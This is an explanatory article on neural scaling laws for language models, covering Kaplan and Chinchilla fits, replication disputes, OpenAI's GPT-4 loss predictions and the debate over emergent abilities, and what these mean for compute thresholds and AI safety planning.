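# Scaling laws and predictability as a basis for AI safety strategy

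## What scaling laws are and how a safety strategy rests on them

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it: the amount of computation, the size of the network and the quantity of data. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the formula is usually a power law, and it fits the results closely over many orders of magnitude. From about 2020, developers used these formulas to plan large training runs. People concerned with AI safety saw a second use for them. If ability grows predictably with the size of a training run, companies and governments can estimate when a dangerous ability will arrive and prepare for it. Only the first of several steps in that argument rests on a scaling law in the strict sense.

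### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a parameter or weight. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

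Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, today trillions of tokens, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Loss measures how well the model predicts these tokens, and lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 at one in ten, and 4.61 at one in a hundred.

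Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. The finished model also uses computing power, called inference compute, each time it answers, and it can use a lot when it reasons at length before replying. The classic scaling laws describe pretraining, but since the start of 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

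Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Doubling either the number of parameters or the number of training tokens roughly doubles the compute, because every token has to pass through the network. The largest runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Why a power law is a straight line

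In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth. A loss of 4.00 then falls to 3.60, to 3.24 and to 2.92. Each gain is slightly smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much additional compute. Plotted on ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply and then flattens as compute grows.

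On logarithmic axes, equal ratios span equal distances, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Each tenfold increase in compute moves a point the same distance to the right, and each 10% cut in the loss moves it the same distance down, so the points fall on a straight line. With loss *L*, compute *C* and two fitted constants *a* and *b*, the law *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup> becomes log *L* = log *a* − *b* log *C*, which is the equation of a line with slope −*b*.

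Scaling laws are useful in practice because a straight line is easy to extend. A developer can train a few small, cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a model that would cost a thousand times as much. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Many fitted laws therefore include an irreducible loss that remains at any scale, and only the loss above it follows the straight line.

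Studies by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020 and by the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model in 2022 made the method standard. Both teams found that loss falls smoothly with scale, but they disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The pattern has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but it could fail at scales nobody has tried.

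### Five inferences, from compute to a date

Written out in full, the safety strategy looks like this.

1. Compute predicts loss. The developer knows the budget of chips and weeks before a run begins, and so can estimate the loss of a model that does not exist yet. This buys the safety planner lead time, as much as it takes to finance and complete the run. Taken alone it is of little use, since a loss of 2.0 harms nobody and does not reveal what the model will be able to do.
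2. Loss predicts task performance. Researchers use the term downstream performance for results on tasks of interest, such as answering exam questions or writing code. If downstream performance followed from loss, the planner would know before training which tests the next model was going to pass, and could build safeguards for that level of ability in the meantime.
3. Task performance indicates dangerous capability. Evaluators cannot let a model take part in a real attack, so they rely on stand-ins such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work. A good stand-in makes a capability threshold workable: a level of dangerous ability at which a safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The test result also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model can give.
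4. Companies and lawmakers can therefore place tests and duties at chosen amounts of compute. A company can test again each time compute has grown by some factor, small enough that no dangerous ability would appear and mature between two tests. A legislature can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties apply. The planner gets a trigger that works before there is any model to test.
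5. Forecasters can estimate arrival dates from the growth of compute. If a capability needs a certain amount of compute, and the largest runs grow at a known pace, the date follows. This buys warning in months and years, which is what a government needs if it has to pass a law or build up a testing institute.

Suppose a planner knew that some capability appears at ten times the compute of today's largest model and wanted to estimate when it would arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. But better algorithms also let developers get more from each FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by measuring the compute a baseline method would need to reach the same performance. The same report estimates that algorithmic efficiency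 improves roughly threefold per year, but does not exclude anything between twofold and sixfold. At threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about ten months instead of 17. Over the whole range, it takes between eight and twelve months.

The adjustment can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, so a rule based on raw FLOP would have singled out GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

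The five inferences need different amounts of evidence. A legal filter needs only a loose correlation. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. They would use it to select models for closer scrutiny, but advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

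A test schedule requires more than that, because it is safe only if ability does not jump between tests. Its designers therefore need a bound on how fast performance can change with scale. Forecasting dates requires still more, because forecasters must know the amount of compute at which a given ability appears. Both depend heavily on predicting task performance from loss, and some researchers have doubted that step for nearly as long as scaling laws have existed.

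### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) stated both the premise of the strategy and the main objection to it. Its authors worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, and several had also worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper. The premise is that loss on a broad body of text falls predictably when a developer scales up model size, data and compute in the right proportions, and that lower loss goes along with better average performance across many tasks. That average is of limited use to a safety planner, who usually worries about one ability in particular.

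When performance on a task does follow a smooth trend, developers can use the trend to make decisions, as Ganguli and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They asked language models of increasing size to predict how people would rate films on a scale from one to five, given each person's age, gender, occupation and earlier ratings. The typical error fell steadily, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. For comparison, random guessing gives 1.91, predicting every film's average rating gives 0.98, and the best specialised system reached 0.82. They estimated from the trend that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system, more than four thousand times as many as GPT-3. Such a long extrapolation is imprecise, but it gives a developer enough reason not to pursue the approach.

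Other tasks showed no such trend. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language understanding where guessing earns 25 percent, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30 percent at every size below 6 billion parameters, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved the problem grew very little as model size increased about a hundredfold, then rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

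Researchers came to use the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are near chance level in smaller models and appear in larger ones without a visible trend beforehand. The 2022 evidence for them is thin. The two Gopher figures come from models that differ almost fifty-fold in size, so they show a large gain but not the size at which it occurred. The 8 percent result at 13 billion parameters was arguably a warning to anyone tracking addition. Ganguli and colleagues had only their own experience to support their estimate that such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

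They explain that a jump can coexist with a smooth loss curve because loss is an average over a vast body of text. Any one task is a tiny slice of that text, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. They compare this with weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a given day. This does not explain which abilities will jump or at what scale, and they wrote that they did not know when or why jumps happen. The downstream gap is the difference between how well scale predicts loss and how well it predicts downstream performance. Four years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable these jumps are.

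Better forecasts of test scores would not cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this with records from a set of more than 7,000 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida. They showed language models 50 labelled examples, then asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Accuracy and racial bias both rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was 63 percent accurate, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that scores defendants for this purpose. Among people who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white defendants when the prompt mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it did not. The ratio for COMPAS is 1.92.

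The authors think no one should use language models for this, and they warn that the dataset has serious measurement errors. Their point is that the models had the ability at all, though nobody had built them for it. Accuracy here improved without a dramatic jump, so a forecaster who thought to measure it could have extrapolated it easily enough. Users can find such abilities before developers do. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, worked out how to steer the game to any subject they liked, which gave them general access to the underlying model.

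Some harms follow smooth trends. Ganguli and colleagues had models of different sizes continue samples of text from the internet and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Larger models produced steadily more toxic language, even though their loss was lower. It is unclear how much of the difference a human reader would notice.

The paper's policy argument starts with the effect of predictability on investment. Scaling laws turn a speculative research project into something closer to engineering, in which a known sum buys a roughly known improvement, and this "de-risks" spending on large models. Scientific curiosity and prestige also encourage developers to build them. About a year after GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, the United States and Britain announced models of similar size in quick succession. Yet because some of what these models can do is unpredictable,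 their developers cannot say in advance what they are about to release. Predictable scaling could therefore give safety planners warning time, but it also speeds up the development they need warning of. The paper discusses the second effect far more than the first.

Based on that diagnosis, Ganguli and colleagues recommended publicly supported computing power for academics, so that people outside industry could study large models, and more and better red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its harms before release. They also recommended experiments with new forms of corporate and government oversight, and evaluation tools that search for unknown abilities as well as measuring known ones. They called for systematic research on how often abrupt jumps occur, on what kinds of task, and whether any leading indicator precedes them. None of these proposals ties a test or a legal duty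 to a given amount of compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act later did so.

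## Predicting loss from compute, parameters and data

To fit a scaling law, researchers train small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, choose a formula with a few free constants, and use an algorithm to find the values that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. The real test is how well the formula predicts a run that was not used in the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a useful scaling law as one that predicts such runs at the scale where somebody has to make a decision, even if its formula is inelegant.

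### Kaplan's power laws

Earlier researchers had found power laws in smaller experiments. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended them to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found one law for each resource, valid when the other resources are not in short supply:

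*L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

*L* = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *D*)<sup>0.095</sup>

*L* = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *C* the compute in petaflop-days, each worth 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A fourth formula merges the first two, so that a shortage of either parameters or data holds the loss up:

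*L* = [(*N<sub>c</sub>*/*N*)<sup>*α<sub>N</sub>*/*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup> + *D<sub>c</sub>*/*D*]<sup>*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup>

The exponent determines how much the loss falls as compute increases. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.891, a cut of about 11 percent. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day, 2.37 at ten and 2.11 at a hundred. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

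A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and at fixed compute, doubling the model size means halving the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the data as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd given the loss exponents, since adding data lowers the loss faster than adding parameters does. The split favors model size because a larger model learns more from each token and reaches a given loss with fewer of them. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, Gopher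 and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG differ threefold in size, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves, but they noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under the compute law, loss falls with an exponent of 0.050. But the recommended amount of data grows so slowly that the data law allows an exponent of only 0.03, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at roughly 10<sup>4</sup> petaflop-days (about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP), a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in scale, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. The largest training runs since then have probably used more than a hundred times that much compute. For 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.32, far below the 1.7 by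 which they expected it to break down.

### Chinchilla's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways. In the first, they trained each size of model on several amounts of text and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best model for that budget. The third method fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

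*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> = 1.693 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.339</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.285</sup>

(The published text rounds the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28.) *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The three methods give exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold.

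The formula implies that the models of the day were trained on too little text. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.22, so most of the avoidable loss came from the shortage of data. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.09 and 0.14, and its predicted loss is 1.92, compared with 1.97 for Gopher.

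That small difference in loss came with a large difference in ability. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0, and did better on most other tasks. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4 percent for June 2023, which Chinchilla beat more than a year early. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting compute differently between parameters and data. A cleaner test at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP compared a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size Kaplan's law recommends, with one of 2.80 billion, and the smaller model performed better. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of compute, which complicates any plan to regulate models or schedule tests by compute.

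### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model that stopped early did so before the rate had fallen and looked worse than it should have. However, two papers from June 2024 found that this explains little of the gap.

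Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with ten million other parameters, and many of Kaplan's models were small. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula, in which the exponent is about 0.5, to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they counted parameters as Kaplan had, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with every parameter counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

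Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Their starting point is Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had lowered to 0.73 with an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. On one of their two datasets, the steps had these effects:

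| Setup | Exponent for model size | Growth of the best model for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.84 | 6.8-fold |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1-fold |
| Shorten the warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 | 4.0-fold |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 3.7-fold |
| Tune the optimiser and batch size to each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 3.1-fold |

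Counting matters here too, but it explains well under half the gap, so the two papers disagree about the main cause, though both arrive at Chinchilla's answer. The reproduction in the first row of the table should worry forecasters. Its points lay almost perfectly on a line, with an *R*² of 0.999, where 1 means that the line accounts for all the variation. But the slope was wrong because the training setup systematically handicapped small models. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the same line describes well-trained models.

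Pearce and Song also explained why the two teams disagreed about how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's team counted parameters differently and used small models, and its formula has no floor below which loss cannot fall. In Chinchilla's formula, the loss above the floor falls much faster, with an exponent that Pearce and Song put at 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. But for a model like Chinchilla, little of the loss is above the floor, so the total falls by only about 3 percent. Kaplan's figure of 11 percent is fairly accurate for small models far from the floor but too high for large ones.

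### What was wrong with Chinchilla's third fit

Chinchilla's own numbers had a flaw. The formula implied that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods, and the model DeepMind actually trained, pointed to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, went looking for the reason at Epoch AI, a research institute. They did not have the data, so they recovered it from a figure in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. That gave them 245 models. They set aside five outliers that had seen very little text for their size, and refitted the formula:

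*L* = 1.817 + 482.0/*N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2085.4/*D*<sup>0.366</sup>

The new fit matches the recovered data far better and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods. The original fit had two errors. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. More seriously, the fitting algorithm stopped too early. It is meant to stop once further steps hardly reduce the error, but DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all models instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this.

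The early stop also explains why the 2022 paper reported an implausibly narrow 80 percent confidence interval for the size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had fewer than 500. When the data were resampled to measure uncertainty, the algorithm barely moved from its starting values, so every repetition gave nearly the same answer.

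The replication strengthened the case for the main recommendation, to grow parameters and data equally, but it revised the constants, which other researchers had already built on. The estimate of the irreducible loss rose by 0.12, and Chinchilla's loss is only 0.16 above the new estimate. Anyone who had used the old constants to judge how much improvement remained would have greatly overestimated it.

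### How much depends on the analyst

Chinchilla's fit came under scrutiny because the paper gave enough detail for others to check it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found analysis code for only 19. More than half gave little or no detail on how the curves were fitted, and most did not meaningfully validate the result. Only 13 reported training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

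They then refitted the laws, changing one decision at a time, on the recovered Chinchilla data, Porian's models and new models of their own with up to a billion parameters. Dropping the larger models from the fit greatly changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, as did using one learning rate for every size. When they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for large budgets came out below 18, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it came out above 22. An analyst who starts with a firm belief about the ratio can therefore build it into the experiment. Kaplan's combined formula did worst, because every way they fitted it led to a recommendation to train on a single token.

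The fitted law depends even on where the search for its constants starts. Chinchilla's standard method, still widely used according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), starts from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. On their own models, Li and colleagues found that this thorough search often gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's published one, probably because many sets of constants fit about equally well.

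Most of this instability is in the best ratio of data to parameters, but a safety planner cares more about the loss. At a given compute budget, loss changes little near the best ratio, so analysts who disagree about the ideal model size can still agree closely on the loss. At Gopher's compute, for example, the refitted formula gives losses that differ by less than 0.01 for models with 40 billion and 70 billion parameters.

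That protection ends when a developer moves away from the ratios in the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to models that all shared one ratio, then tested them on models with other ratios. The average *R*² was 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. Better formulas may help. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which model size and data interact. In one test, its error on the most distant extrapolation was about a sixth of the error from Chinchilla's formula, but in another test the two formulas performed almost equally well.

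### The GPT-4 predictions

The best-known demonstration that a developer can make such predictions came with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run. It fitted a power law with a floor, *L* = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

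OpenAI also predicted a measure closer to ability than loss is: GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute, and extrapolated it from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the predictions for four of the other groups as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

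Because very low pass rates are hard to measure, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This restriction matters a great deal for safety because it excludes emergent abilities, which are by definition near zero in small models. The HumanEval result is evidence that developers can extrapolate abilities that small models already show weakly, but it has no bearing on abilities they do not show at all.

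OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. OpenAI called accurate prediction of capabilities important for safety and said it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before future large training runs began.

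Outsiders could not check much of OpenAI's GPT-4 demonstration, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training compute, and its plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The demonstration covers one run, by a developer who controlled the training method at every scale and chose which results to show. It is still the right kind of test, because the predictions came before the outcome.

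### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking each molecule. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of molecules, so they know when it will fail. Researchers have proposed several derivations of scaling laws.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) offers one explanation, based on geometry, for why loss follows a power law in the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan assume that each data item consists of many numbers but that the data varies in only *d* independent ways. A network with more parameters can divide this *d*-dimensional space into smaller regions and approximate the right answer in each. With *N* regions, each has a width of about *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, and if the loss falls as the fourth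 power of the width, it is proportional to *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>. The theory held up well in artificial setups where they could choose *d*. For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions and Chinchilla's 0.34 about 12, so the theory can be no more certain than the measured exponent.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead supposes that a network learns discrete skills, most frequently used first. If the *k*-th most common skill comes up in proportion to *k*<sup>−(1+*α*)</sup>, then a network that has learned the first *n* skills still incurs loss on all the rarer ones, and these losses add up to roughly *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>, a power law. This account is attractive because it allows the network to learn each skill suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues call their evidence from real language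 models tentative, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

A third explanation concerns how networks store information. A layer that works with lists of *m* numbers can represent far more than *m* features if it lets them overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that when superposition is strong, the loss follows 1/*m* for many kinds of data, and that four families of open models fit this prediction. If developers keep a network's proportions fixed as it grows, parameters increase as the cube of *m*, so the loss should fall as *N*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which is close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34.

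None of the three theories is enough on its own to justify extrapolation. Each derives the power law from a condition that a developer would have to know still holds at the larger scale: that new data adds no dimensions, that the frequency of rare skills falls off at the same rate as that of common ones, or that interference remains the main source of error. Researchers can't tell from the curve which theory is right, since all three predict the same shape. The superposition theory comes closest to being useful, because it ties the exponent to something researchers can measure inside a model. For now, the main reason to extrapolate by another factor of ten is that the trend has held so far.

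### Finite text and the view from the frontier

Chinchilla's recommendation that data grow as the square root of compute makes text a limiting resource, because a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers will be training on roughly the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train models on more data than is compute-optimal.

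Once the dataset stops growing, adding parameters can reduce only the second term of Chinchilla's formula, not the data term. Developers can repeat text, but every run behind the formula used less than one full pass over its dataset, so the fit doesn't cover repeated data. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that synthetic data, transfer from fields where data is plentiful and more efficient learning could sustain progress. Each of these changes how much a token reduces loss, so a developer would have to fit the constants again.

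People outside the leading companies would find it hard to establish whether pretraining loss at the frontier still followed the curve in 2025 and 2026. Recent capability gains are not enough evidence, because they have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, which a pretraining loss curve does not cover. A disappointing improvement from a larger run would not prove that the law had failed, because the law predicts small improvements. With the refitted constants, the best possible loss is 1.88 at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 1.86 at 10<sup>27</sup>. The standard error on the loss floor alone is 0.03, which is larger than the gain from that tenfold increase in compute, and the constants apply only to DeepMind's 2022 data and methods. An outsider would need results from the developer's own small runs and the frontier model's final loss to tell whether the model is on its curve.

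## Why task performance is harder to predict than loss

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss has to be converted into scores on particular tasks, and this conversion goes wrong in several ways. Some errors come from how researchers score the tasks, which a safety planner could fix by measuring performance differently, but others seem to come from the models themselves.

### Abilities that appear without warning

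*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities from published results. As training compute increases, scores on these abilities stay near chance at first, then climb well above chance. The paper concluded that nobody could predict the climb by extrapolating from smaller models, because their scores show no upward trend.

Some of their examples come from LaMDA and PaLM, two families of Google language models.

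| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
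| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The largest figure is almost 30,000 times the smallest. Each is the compute of the smallest model that clearly beat chance. The next model down was often many times smaller, so the compute needed to beat chance could be a good deal lower than the figure given.

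The Word in Context benchmark shows how performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts. GPT-3 scored at chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But more scale turned out to be enough. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

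Wei and colleagues do not claim that an ability needs a fixed amount of compute. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model trained with less compute did better. Better training data may explain the difference. If a regulator had based a compute threshold on GPT-3's results, it would have been too high for PaLM.

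Methods for improving a model's performance can also be emergent, working only above a certain scale. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at roughly 100 billion. A developer who had tested it only on small models would have had good reason to drop it. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, so this threshold fell too.

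Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell steadily as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. This is evidence against the claim that small models give no warning, but Wei and colleagues did not see how to use it to predict when the scores would rise.

### How a harsh metric produces a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same kind of observation to argue that the sudden jump comes from the metric and that the models themselves improve smoothly.

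Suppose an answer is *n* tokens long and the grader gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
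| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The loss on a token is −log *p*, so the score on an answer of *n* tokens is *e*<sup>−*n* × loss</sup>. A gradual fall in loss therefore produces a steep rise in the score, and the rise is steeper for longer answers. The last column shows the number of mistakes instead, which changes in proportion to the accuracy per token.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. When the model has a 0.50 chance of getting each token right, it gets about one answer in a thousand right. On a 200-question test, it would usually score zero, and a researcher would record that it cannot do the task.

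Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exact answers, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. They then generated many more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, beat chance even on exact answers.

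They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench. These appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and more than 92 percent of them appeared under just two. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only when the model's top choice among several options is right. They rescored LaMDA's public outputs on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately chose harsh metrics to produce apparent emergent abilities in image networks.

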